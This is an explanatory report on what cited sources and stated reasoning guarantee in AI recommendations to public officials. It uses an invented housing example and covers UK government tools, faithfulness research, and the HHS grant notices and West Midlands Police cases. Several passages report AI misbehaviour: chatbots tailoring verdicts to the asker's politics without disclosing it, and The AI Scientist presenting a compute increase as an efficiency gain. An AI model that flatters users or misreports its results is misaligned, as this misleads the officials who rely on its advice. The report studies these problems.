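# Verifiable citations and explained reasoning in AI recommendations to public officials: what they can and cannot guarantee

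## How an AI system produces a cited and explained recommendation

Governments use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to find evidence, summarise documents and draft advice. Sometimes the output is a recommendation that an official choose or reject a course of action. Language models can write fluent text that is false, so departments commonly want such output to cite its sources and explain its reasoning, and they tell officials to check it. How much these safeguards guarantee depends on how the system produced the citations and reasons, which a reader usually cannot tell from the output alone.

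An invented example will help here and later. A housing minister has money for one of two rent-support schemes. One would pay low-income tenants a monthly allowance. The other would give one-off grants to tenants who have fallen behind on their rent and face eviction. The minister's office asks an AI system which to fund and receives a single page recommending the grants. It makes four claims, each with a citation:

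- According to the evaluation of a pilot, arrears grants cut evictions by a fifth.
- According to the national auditor, grants cost less per household to administer than allowances.
- According to a journal article, landlords raise rents where tenants receive allowances.
- According to an official statistical release, 200,000 households are behind on their rent.

A short paragraph then explains that grants prevent more evictions per pound spent, and that part of any allowance ends up with landlords. The reasons stated in a recommendation are its rationale.

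### How a model writes

A language model is a very large set of numbers used to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. Developers train the model by running enormous quantities of text through it, having it predict each next word, and adjusting the numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. DSIT's *Redbox*, a public record in which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described a chatbot for civil servants, gives the same account of the models inside that tool. Further training on answers that people or other models have rated teaches the model to follow instructions.

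A language model predicts text one token at a time, and a token is roughly three quarters of an English word. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text in its input. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the input, and runs the model again.

The model doesn't look anything up during that loop. It generates a citation the same way it generates the rest of the sentence, producing a surname, a year and a title that are each probable given the words before them. For the model to cite a document it has not more or less memorised, other software must either put the document into the input beforehand or attach the citation afterwards.

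### Three routes to a citation

A model that has no documents to consult can cite only what it retained from training. This often works for a famous report that thousands of web pages mention. It works less well for something like the journal article on rents and allowances, which the training text may have mentioned twice or never. In that case, the most probable continuation can be a fabricated source that combines a real housing economist and a real journal with a title that nobody ever published. Recall can also produce a misapplied source, which is a real work cited for a claim it does not contain. That error is harder to spot because the title appears in a library catalogue. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, from the UK's information regulator, the ICO, warns public bodies that the requests they receive may have been drafted with AI and may refer to case law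 or ICO decisions that do not exist.

Redbox could fail in this way. Civil servants could use it with or without uploading documents, and DSIT listed as a risk that some people used only the chat and expected it to work like a search engine. But Redbox did not search the internet. It treated hyperlinks as plain text, so when someone pasted a web address, the model received only the text of the address and not the contents of the page.

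The usual remedy is retrieval, which means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) ran its own version of Redbox and described the steps in DBT's *Redbox*. Software cuts each document into chunks, and a separate model converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The same model converts the user's question into a vector, which the software compares with those of the chunks. The software then gives the language model the closest chunks along with the question. DBT measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It set the threshold for relevance at 0.65.

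A source retrieved this way almost always exists, at least where the software writes the reference from its own files instead of leaving the model to type it. Other errors are still possible. A relevant passage that scores 0.6 never reaches the model, and the finished page doesn't show that it was left out. Splitting documents into chunks can also separate a passage from its context. The auditor's sentence about low administrative costs might concern a third scheme, named only in a heading in the previous chunk. DSIT warned that converting files to text for Redbox could lose headings, tables and footnotes altogether. A model given good documents can still answer from its training and cite whichever document best matches the answer.

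A system can also write first and find its sources later. A second program takes each finished sentence, searches for a passage that resembles it, and attaches the best match. Some designs add another model to judge whether the passage supports the sentence, and delete or rewrite the sentence if it doesn't. Again the sources are real, but a passage can resemble a sentence and still contradict it. A passage reporting that grants did not reduce evictions shares nearly all its words with one reporting that they did. Because the search starts from the conclusion, it is also more likely to find material that agrees. And the matched document cannot have influenced the sentence, which was written before the search. Officials do much the same thing, often respectably, when they draft a paragraph from memory and then look for a footnote. The footnote shows that support can be found, but it shows little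 about why they believed the claim.

Many products combine these methods. DBT described an "agentic" design, in which the model decides which tools to call for a given question and how to combine their outputs. Different methods could have produced the four citations on the housing page, and the citations would still look alike.

### The rationale, the chain of thought and the summary

The stated reasons have a similar problem. Many current models write a long working text, called the chain of thought, before they answer. For the housing question, it might run to several pages in which the model lists considerations, compares costs, and restarts after an error. Because each new token depends on all the text so far, this working text can affect the answer that follows it. But if the page opens with "Fund the grants" and gives the rationale underneath, the model wrote the choice before the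 rationale. The wording of the rationale therefore cannot have produced the choice, though it may still accurately describe what did.

Readers often see only a summary of the chain of thought. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary, and other companies have since done the same. One recommendation may therefore have up to three texts behind it: the chain of thought, the summary and the rationale. In the housing case, the chain of thought might include a remark that the minister's office seems to prefer grants. The summary might reduce several pages to "compared the schemes on cost and effectiveness", and the rationale would mention evictions per pound. An official who asks to see the model's reasoning and is given the summary may not see the most informative line in the chain of thought.

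### Four questions about the housing page

An official checking the page could ask four things about it, and the page can pass on one and fail on the next.

1. Does the source exist? The official looks for the journal article and either finds it or doesn't. This is the cheapest check, and a clerk or a program can do it.
2. Does the source support the claim? The auditor's report is real, but someone has to open it and see whether the passage, read on its own, says that grants cost less to run than allowances.
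3. Is the selection of evidence fair? Suppose that two later evaluations found no effect on evictions and the page leaves them out. All four citations are then real and accurate, and the minister is still misinformed. The property at stake is completeness, and nobody can check it from the page alone, because the check requires knowing what else there was to cite.
4. Did the stated sources and reasons produce the recommendation? If the system would have recommended grants whatever the evaluation had found, because the request hinted at that answer, then the rationale is unfaithful even if every sentence in it is true. Reading the page more carefully won't reveal this. Someone has to change the input and see whether the answer moves, or look inside the model.

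The last two can go wrong together even when every statement is true. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, gives an example, though it doesn't name the model. The prompt asked for replies to two emails, one from the office of a centre-left German politician who favoured strong AI regulation and one from the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right, who worried about its burdens. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The first reply found the case for strong regulation better supported, "with Medium confidence", while the second found the case for caution better supported, with the same confidence.

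This test was small and fairly leading. The emails stated each office's worries as well as its name, and the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. AlgorithmWatch adds that in some cases similar changes had no such effect. But official guidance encourages civil servants to include this kind of context when they prompt a chatbot, and a minister who received only one of the two replies would have had no reason to suspect that the other existed.

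### Parlex, Redbox and DBT Assist

The UK publishes unusually detailed records of its tools. Parlex, built by the government's Incubator for AI, helps civil servants search what members of Parliament have said. DSIT's *Parlex*, the record published in December 2025, lists ministers' private offices among the tool's users. These small teams, which manage a minister's papers, use it to prepare briefings and debates. About 400 civil servants had registered for the pilot.

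Parlex indexes new parliamentary documents each day and converts their text to vectors. When a user enters a query, it retrieves the nearest passages and ranks them by relevance. If the user wants a summary, Parlex sends those passages to a language model (a version of GPT-4o from August 2024), along with details of the parliamentarians concerned and, optionally, the user's role and task. The model then writes a summary that cites the items found. A pink border marks the text as AI-generated, and links lead to the original record.

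This design is strong for showing that a cited speech exists, and it helps the official check whether the speech supports the claim, since they can click through and read it. It is weaker at ensuring that nothing relevant is missing. When DSIT wrote the record, Parlex held Hansard, the official report of debates, only from 2020, and written questions from 2014. If the housing minister's staff asked where a veteran member stood on rent support, the search could not return a decisive speech from 2016. DSIT acknowledges that the search may miss relevant content and that summaries may omit crucial context. It tells users to verify the output and never to treat a summary as a definitive source. The prompt also includes the user's role and task. AlgorithmWatch varied this sort of context in its test, but did not test Parlex.

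The government has described Parlex in two ways. DSIT's case study was titled *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis*, but a minister told Parliament that Parlex was a search and analysis tool and involved no novel forecasting system (*Government*, 2025, on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions and answers). The two descriptions overlap in practice, because an official planning the next announcement can use a summary of how members have reacted to rent policy as a forecast.

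Redbox was the more general tool, a chat interface to several commercial models with as little as possible added. By February 2025, some 2,000 people in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and No 10 were using it. The central team retired its code in December 2025, by which time DBT's version had grown into a separate product, now called DBT Assist. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026), written by its makers, describes how DBT Assist cites specific pages, which makes checking support much quicker than a link to a 90-page document would. The tool also includes a Submissions Checker. A submission is the standard written advice on which a British minister takes a decision, and the checker comments on a draft's argument and evidence before it goes to the minister. The paper quotes a policy adviser who found it "impressive", but this doesn't measure how many errors it catches. Such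 a checker can test the evidence in a draft more easily than it can detect missing evidence. This report covers trials of government tools later.

In July 2026 the government broke up DSIT and moved responsibility for AI adoption in the public sector to the Cabinet Office, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) explains. DBT also got a longer name, but DBT Assist is still called that.

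### What reaches ministers

AI-prepared material can reach British ministers. DBT wrote that its early tool's outputs "may influence and shape the decision-making process" through how they select and present information. According to Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026), official guidance now covers how to prompt a model for a draft submission, and requires officials to read the draft for accuracy and check "that all sources are verified". That instruction addresses the first of the four questions and perhaps the second. The Institute for Government, a think tank, worries more about what such a check would miss. Its *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* argues that a model's first draft may implicitly rank some political principles above others, and that an official who fails to notice will pass that ranking on to a minister who doesn't share it. On the housing page, "evictions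 prevented per pound" is a ranking of this kind. A minister who cared most about steady incomes for poor tenants might have chosen the allowance on the same evidence.

Practice differs between departments. In April 2026 DBT said that its staff used Copilot and DBT Assist for initial drafts, summaries and research, with mandatory human review (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Business and Trade*, 2026). Defence officials may use approved tools to help draft policy (Parallel Parliament, *Ministry of Defence*, 2026). The Foreign Office's minister said that staff routinely used AI for subject research but did not use it to draft policy advice (Parallel Parliament, *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*, 2026). The Foreign Office's practice keeps the model's prose out of the advice, but does less to keep out the model's selection of evidence, which happens at the research stage.

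It is much harder to find out how often any of this happens, especially at the centre of government. Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025) confirms that Redbox was available in the Prime Minister's Office. But when a member of Parliament asked in May 2025 whether officials used AI tools to write submissions to the Prime Minister, the minister only referred to an answer from January, as Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2025) shows. The January question, also on Parallel Parliament, was about the purposes for which No 10 staff had used AI, and the answer listed some published frameworks but named no purpose. The government also does not count how many of its replies to written parliamentary questions involve AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026).

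Freedom of information requests have been a little more successful. New Scientist obtained a handful of ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, including one asking why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI. Broader requests failed. DSIT refused one for ministers' chatbot records because checking whether it held any would take more than 24 hours of work (*Response*, 2025). Departments also told New Scientist that they kept no record of prompts typed into Redbox, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). The ICO says that prompts and outputs made for work can be requested if the public body holds them, so requests can't recover prompts that a department didn't keep.

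Even a clear answer about whether a minister uses chatbots may settle less than it seems to. Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had used no chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. That covers only the ministers' own use, not what their officials used to prepare their papers. In Germany, the digital ministry told AlgorithmWatch that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his ministerial role. Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spent an hour or two a day using them to structure his thoughts.

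Some governments ask for disclosure. The Australian Department of Finance's guidance requires staff to declare AI use when AI-generated content significantly influences decision-making, including policy and advice. The British ministers who answered Parliament's questions about drafting wrote about checking, approval and personal responsibility, but none mentioned telling the reader which parts a model had written.

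## What a citation or a stated reason can establish in principle

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual formal test of whether a source supports a claim. A sentence is "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies particular passages with it and an ordinary reader of those passages would be willing to put "According to these passages" in front of it. On the housing page, an official would ask whether it is fair to write, "According to the national auditor, grants cost less per household to administer than allowances."

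A sentence has to be clear before it can be tested against its source. "They cost less to run" is ambiguous, so the tester replaces "they" with what it means in context and tests the resulting sentence. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whether a sentence was clear before showing them the source, because people who can see the source are more forgiving of gaps. Under their instructions, a sentence fails if it drops important context or changes even a small detail. If the pilot cut evictions by a fifth only among tenants who also received debt advice, the first claim on the housing page fails.

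A sentence can pass this test and still be false, because Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures. The report of a badly designed pilot can fully support a claim about what the pilot achieved. The definition also doesn't cover the recommendation itself, because it applies only to declarative sentences and "Fund the grants" is an instruction. An official could rewrite it as "The minister should fund the grants", which is testable but fails because none of the four sources contains any advice to this minister.

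### Citation recall and citation precision

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) turns this test into two scores for a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of statements about the outside world whose citations fully support them. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Both are needed because a system could get high recall by citing every page on the internet after every sentence.

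Apart from the instruction to fund the grants, the housing page contains four cited claims and, in the rationale, two uncited ones. Suppose an official opens the sources and finds that the auditor's passage is about a third scheme, while the other three sources support the claims they are cited for.

| Statement | Citation | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrears grants cut evictions by a fifth in a pilot | Evaluation | Yes |
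| Grants cost less per household to administer | Auditor's report | No |
| Landlords raise rents where tenants receive allowances | Journal article | Yes |
| 200,000 households are behind on their rent | Statistical release | Yes |
| Grants prevent more evictions per pound spent | None | – |
| Part of any allowance ends up with landlords | None | – |

Recall is 3/6, or 50%, and precision is 3/4, or 75%. Real systems have scored about as badly. Liu and colleagues measured average recall of 51.5% and average precision of 74.5% across four AI search engines in early 2023. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that only 47.1% of the cited statements that could be scored in Google's AI Overviews on medical questions were supported.

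Sometimes a statement needs two sources. Suppose the system replaces the auditor's report with one document on the cost of running grants and another on the cost of running allowances. Neither supports the comparison alone, but together they do. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting citation toward precision if the statement's citations together support all of it and no single one does so alone. Precision is (F + J)/N, where F is the number of citations that give full support, J is the number that qualify under this rule, and N is the total number of citations. The revised page has a precision of (3 + 2)/5, or 100%, and a recall of 4/6.

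Other scorers use looser rules. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a test for systems that write research summaries, also accepts support from sources cited in neighbouring sentences. Under that rule, the journal article cited a few lines earlier could count as support for the sentence about allowances ending up with landlords, which would raise recall without any change to the text. The same benchmark counts a citation as precise if it supports at least one claim in its sentence, so a citation that supports only part of the sentence can get full marks. Anyone comparing two products on "citation accuracy" would need to know which rules each vendor used.

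### From supported sentences to a recommendation

A long briefing can contain errors even when each claim is very likely to have support. Suppose a briefing has 20 cited claims, each with a 0.95 probability of having support. If the errors are independent, the probability that all 20 have support is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. On average, one claim will be unsupported. If exactly one is, an official who checks five claims at random has a one in four chance of finding it. To be 95% sure that every claim in the briefing has support, the department would need a system that supports each claim correctly about 99.7% of the time.

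Independence is a strong assumption. If the system misreads one report and cites it for five claims, all five may fail together. Such clustering raises the chance of an error-free briefing above 0.36, up to 0.95 if all 20 claims hold or fail together, but briefings with errors then tend to contain more of them. Claims also differ in importance. The case for grants would probably still hold if the figure for households in arrears were wrong, but not if the pilot result were wrong.

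The recommendation may be unsupported even if all 20 claims have support, because it also depends on which evidence the system selected, what it inferred from that evidence, and what it treated as valuable. Citations on individual sentences don't cover these.

Recall and precision do not measure selection, so the housing page in the earlier example scores no lower for leaving out two later evaluations that found no effect on evictions. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further score, contradiction transparency, to catch omissions like this. It is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports. The pilot's evaluation conflicts with each of the two later ones, so the housing page would score 0 out of 2. But the formula counts only sources that the system retrieved. If the search never found the later evaluations, the score would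 not detect their omission.

The inference on the housing page is also weak. The rationale is that grants prevent more evictions per pound than allowances, but none of the four cited claims is about how allowances affect evictions. The auditor's comparison, which the page misreports, covers only administration, not the total cost of either scheme. The reduction in evictions of "a fifth" is also relative. If five in every hundred tenants in arrears would otherwise lose their homes, cutting that by a fifth saves one household per hundred grants, which may or may not be good value.

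Rasheed and colleagues describe a real case of this from an evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes papers. Its task was to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network while maintaining accuracy. Accuracy rose, but computation also rose by 23%, and the system's paper presented this as improved training efficiency. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that AI research agents frequently oversimplified or went beyond the evidence they cited.

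Rasheed and colleagues propose that AI systems record a graph linking sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. Each step would carry a label such as "deduction" or "induction", and each link a label such as "supports" or "contradicts". The graph would help an official find the missing comparison between the schemes. It would help less with the choice to judge them by evictions instead of steady incomes, because none of the labels describes that choice. A source might show that voters care more about evictions, but deciding to follow the voters is another value judgement. The graph also relies on a model to write down its reasoning steps, so an official would still have to ask whether those steps contributed to the answer.

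### Two meanings of faithfulness

Researchers test stated reasoning in two main ways. A consistency test checks whether the written steps agree with the answer. An intervention test changes a step and checks whether the answer changes too. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) explains both with a small arithmetic example.

In a task from Wang and colleagues, a model receives an arithmetic problem, writes one intermediate step, and then gives the result. All numbers wrap around at 97, so −1 becomes 96. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a correct model writes 18 − 19 and then 96. But it may have worked out 96 directly from the original problem, without using the middle step. To find out, the experimenter replaces the 18 with another number, such as 50. A model that uses the step now answers 31, because 50 − 19 is 31, while a model that ignores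 it still answers 96. Wang and colleagues call the first stepwise reasoning and the second skip-step reasoning. A consistency test can't distinguish them, because both models write the same consistent chain when nothing is edited.

The housing page passes a consistency test, since its reasons and its recommendation both favour grants. For an intervention test, someone would edit the chain of thought to say that the pilot had no effect on evictions, let the model continue from there, and see whether it still recommended grants.

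Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the same problem as two paths from the prompt to the answer:

```
prompt  →  chain of thought  →  answer
prompt  ─────────────────────→  answer
```

If P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer, they require three things of a faithful chain:

- C should largely determine A. In the notation of information theory, H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the chain is known, should be low.
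- C should contain everything in the prompt that bears on the answer. Once the chain is known, the prompt should tell us almost nothing more about the answer, so I(P; A | C) should be close to zero.
- Changing C should change A, as in the intervention test.

A chain of thought can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Suppose the request mentions that the minister likes grants, and the chain compares costs without mentioning this preference. Changing the cost figures in the chain might well change the recommendation, which would show that the model uses the chain. But the minister's preference may also influence the answer directly, without passing through the chain, and a reader of the chain couldn't see that.

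A preference could go undetected even when all three conditions are met. If it leads the model to write only about evictions, and that one-sided chain then determines the answer, there is no shortcut to detect, but the reader never learns why the model left out incomes. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) describes something close to this on questions with no correct answer, where models narrowed the perspective and built a biased argument for the side the user favoured. The definition in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) would rule this out, because it requires an explanation to identify all the causally important factors, though not every internal computation.

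An answer that doesn't change when the stated reasoning is altered is also hard to interpret. In one test, *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an AI agent to accept a premise denying human-caused climate change, and the agent's final answer barely changed. The paper treats this as evidence that the written reasoning was an after-the-fact justification. It may have been, but a good adviser would also disregard a false premise. Barez and colleagues add that a model may have several routes to the same answer, so removing one changes little, and that an edited chain of reasoning may look unlike anything the model would write, which makes the model's response unpredictable.

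### Does it matter what produced the argument?

Some people doubt that officials need faithfulness at all. Górski (2026) argues this in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, using credit scoring as an example. Górski separates the context of discovery, or how someone arrived at a decision, from the context of justification, or the reasons that can be given for it. People expect a judge to supply the facts, the relevant rules and an argument connecting them, not a record of firing neurons or wandering thoughts. They can assess that justification whatever went on in the judge's head. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) makes a similar distinction: a justification explains why a decision is good, and need not describe how anyone reached it.

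Barez and colleagues, who disagree with this argument, describe a medical version of it. A model might reach the right diagnosis by copying a similar case and then explain it from textbook knowledge, and the explanation would still help a doctor check the diagnosis. They worry that doctors would come to trust such explanations too much, and that systematic errors in the model's actual method would stay hidden.

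Górski's view seems right for one version of the housing question. Suppose everyone agrees that the aim is to prevent evictions, and complete evidence shows that £100,000 prevents five evictions if spent on grants and one if spent on allowances. An official can check and compare both figures. Even if the model chose grants because the minister's office seemed to like them, the recommendation is correct, and the official can establish that without knowing anything about the model.

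Suppose that grants prevent more evictions but allowances give more families a steady income, so either choice is defensible. A model that follows the preferences of whoever asks could send one minister a page about evictions and another a page about incomes, both with perfect citation recall and precision. Each minister would learn that there is a good case for one scheme, but not whether it is better than the case for the other.

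Current models can argue either side of a contested question. In *Advising or Convincing?* (November 2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues put 220 such questions to GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B. Fifty were about public policy, such as whether to replace means-tested welfare with a universal basic income. The researchers first made each model choose a side, then asked it in fresh conversations to argue for each side. Two other models scored every reply from −4 to +4 according to which side it backed. Half the gap between a model's scores for the two requests averaged 3.87 out of a possible 4, and the model's own position had almost no effect.

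The models behaved differently when a user mentioned leaning one way and asked for help thinking a question through. On policy, the GPT, Ministral and Qwen models mostly went along with the user, while Grok moved towards its own position. Sonnet and Muse gave no verdict in about 88% of replies. Across all subjects, replies were one-sidedly critical of the user's position 46% of the time when the model had chosen the other side, and 16% when it agreed. Of the replies that criticised the user's position, 85% didn't disclose that the model had a view. The researchers used one English prompt template for each kind of request and turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, so the rates may differ for a system that reasons at length. Still, the same question can evidently produce different advice for reasons the advice doesn't mention.

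Suppose a system recommends grants 80% of the time when grants are the better choice and 20% of the time when they aren't. A minister who thought grants had a 50% chance of being better should raise that to 80% when the system recommends them. But if the office prefers grants and the system always recommends what the office prefers, it would have recommended grants either way, and the minister should stay at 50%. The facts it presents may still be informative, though a system looking for facts in favour of grants would probably have found some in either case.

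Górski's side has a good reply, which is that an official can ask for the strongest case for each scheme and do the weighing. Why the model would have preferred one scheme then matters much less. The results from Pradhan and colleagues suggest that models would argue both cases well. However, the official then has two briefs instead of a recommendation, and still has to find out what both left out. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how officials use the page. An official who tests it as an argument mostly doesn't need the stated reasons to be faithful, but one who is short of time and treats it as a knowledgeable adviser's verdict needs to know what drove that verdict.

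Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding a model's stated reasoning to a higher standard than a human adviser's, even though human advisers rationalise too. People in important roles are cross-examined against documents and other evidence, whereas users often accept a chain of thought without any such check. Training can teach a model to keep its real objectives out of its written reasoning. Researchers are also allowed to inspect a model's internals in ways that nobody may inspect a person's, which makes it more reasonable to expect faithfulness from a model, provided that the inspection methods work.

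METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that a chain of thought can contain enough information for developers to monitor a model even if it leaves some things out. A developer looking for signs of misconduct across many chains can tolerate some omissions, but the single page a minister reads may leave out the factor that decided the recommendation.

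### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, readers can sometimes rely on a proof without trusting its author. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs that a computer can check. A small trusted program called the kernel checks the proofs, so nobody needs to trust the proofs themselves, as Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture. Others can also export a proof and check it independently, according to de Moura (2026) in *Lean*, a talk by the system's chief architect. De Moura describes a general-purpose AI that translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved that the code was correct for every possible input. Someone still has to read the theorem and decide whether it captures what they mean by "correct". But the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the AI found it or whether its chain of thought was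 faithful.

Parts of the housing page could come close to this. If the page listed the costs and the number of evictions prevented, a program could recompute the evictions prevented per pound. The argument as a whole could not, because new facts can undermine a policy argument but not a valid proof. Once the official finds the two later evaluations, the case for grants may no longer hold, even though every citation on the page still supports its sentence.

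## Official documents found to contain false or misapplied sources

The housing page is invented, but governments have published documents with the same faults. Two cases are documented well enough to examine closely. One concerns a pair of American grant notices that came before a federal judge in August 2026, and the other a British police report about a football match.

### Grant notices on teenage pregnancy

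Since 2010 the US Congress has funded local programmes that aim to reduce teenage pregnancy. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) explains that three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has already proved effective, and the rest to developing and testing new ones. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which runs the scheme, published two notices, one for each kind of grant, inviting applications on new terms. Three days later it cancelled nearly all the existing grants, and in July two counties and two non-profit organisations sued.

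The new terms required every grantee to teach "body literacy", by which HHS meant knowing how a healthy body works. HHS made the scientific case for this in *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026), the notice for proven programmes. It wrote, with a footnote for each claim, that adolescents who receive body literacy education make healthier decisions and that girls who receive it are "much more likely to remain abstinent".

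Kate Talmor, one of the lawyers who signed Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), tried to look up the seven articles in the two notices but could not find five of them as cited. Two appeared to be made up. The other three were not in the journals that HHS named, although different journals had published articles with similar titles.

The plaintiffs argued in their brief, Public Citizen's *Mem in Support of 705 stay* (2026), that even if HHS had muddled the details of three real articles, those articles wouldn't have helped it. HHS had cited one of them for a link between biological awareness and "adolescent sexual decision-making", but the real article analyses rates of sexually transmitted infection among adults with several partners. HHS's version of the title ends with the words "Correlates Among Adolescents", so someone who read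 only the footnote would have thought the study fitted the claim.

HHS cited another of the three for the claim about abstinence. The real article reviews how well various fertility-awareness methods work as family planning. The title, as HHS printed it, calls the article a review of "Effectiveness for Avoiding Pregnancy", and HHS's note underneath says that it highlights gains in knowledge and self-efficacy. Neither mentions abstinence, so an official could have questioned the citation from the footnote alone.

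These references fall between "fabricated" and "misapplied". As printed, they cite articles that don't exist. With the journals and titles corrected, they would have cited real articles that, according to the plaintiffs, don't support the claims, and the problem would have been harder to notice. A department that uses a program to repair faulty references could therefore correct the citations without noticing that they don't support its argument.

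### What the judge decided

Judge Christopher Cooper quoted Talmor's count and called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he did not find that HHS had used AI. The plaintiffs wrote only that it was reasonable to infer this. According to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), HHS did not defend the citations in court. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (2026) reports that the department did not answer the Washington Post's request for comment. The count of five out of seven comes from the plaintiffs' lawyer, but HHS has not disputed it.

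The false citations take up only a few lines of the 61-page opinion, though HealthDay's report gives them a prominent place in the ruling. Cooper had several other reasons for thinking the policy probably "arbitrary and capricious", the American legal term for agency decisions that are unreasonable or not reasonably explained. Seven accurate footnotes would not have resolved them. HHS had told grantees not to "normalize" teenage sex without saying what that meant. It had changed course without properly acknowledging it. It had also made body literacy compulsory for grants that may only repeat proven programmes, though no proven programme seemed to be built around it.

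The opinion also bears on the selection of evidence. The notices required an abstinence approach but did not address evidence, which HHS did not rebut, that programmes teaching only abstinence are generally ineffective at delaying sex or reducing pregnancy. This is the same fault as leaving the two later evaluations off the housing page, and checking the seven articles would not have revealed it. The court learned of the omission because the plaintiffs run or support such programmes and could supply the missing evidence.

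The government's lawyer told the court that the agency had shifted "because of the incoming administration". HHS had already mentioned body literacy in a July 2025 policy notice, almost a year before the notices with the disputed footnotes. It seems much more likely that officials chose the policy and then wanted references for it than that any of the cited articles persuaded them. If so, applicants would have learned very little from correct references about why the policy had changed.

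Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS on 19 August from implementing the new policy while the case continues, including through the two notices. The order kept HHS from awarding the next round of money on the new terms. It did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether Cooper's court or the Court of Federal Claims had the power to do so. HealthDay's headline is therefore only half right. Cooper noted that he was working quickly and without the agency's full record, and that his tentative conclusions might change. He told the parties to propose a timetable for the rest of the case by 1 September, and HHS was free to appeal.

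### The match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham. Before the match, West Midlands Police advised the local safety advisory group, a body that considers the risks of large public events, that the visiting club should receive no tickets for its supporters. The advice caused a national row, and the Home Secretary asked the police inspectorate to examine the evidence behind it. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector dated 14 January 2026, sets out what the force told the group and when:

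- On 1 October 2025 the force held a video meeting with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024.
- On 7 October the force's silver commander, a senior officer planning the operation, briefed the group orally.
- On 10 October the gold commander, who outranks the silver commander, wrote to the group's chair. The letter contained inaccurate statements.
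- On 16 October the force briefed the group orally again. The group settled on its advice, and the chair wrote to Aston Villa the same day recommending that it cut the visitors' allocation to zero.
- On 24 October, after heavy public criticism, the silver commander gave the group a written report so that it could consider the question afresh.

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the written report.

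| What the police reported | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham on 9 November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam | Dutch commanders said 1,200. They recalled mentioning 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
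| 500–600 fans intentionally targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| Those fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police mentioned one flag. Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report refers to a single reported assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown there by a pro-Palestinian group |
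| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The non-existent match is the only item on this list traced to AI. A member of the force told inspectors "in clear terms" that it came from a search using Microsoft Copilot, and called it "an AI hallucination". Cooke does not say which model Copilot was running.

The sentence about Maccabi's last match in Britain may also be the least harmful of the eight, because as quoted it makes no allegation about the club's fans. The other seven distort real events, mostly by exaggerating the disorder in Amsterdam or the visiting fans' responsibility for it. The sentence about the river describes a victim as a group of attackers. Cooke attributes this pattern to confirmation bias, saying the force expected trouble from these supporters and interpreted its information to fit. He found no evidence that antisemitism played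 a part in the recommendation.

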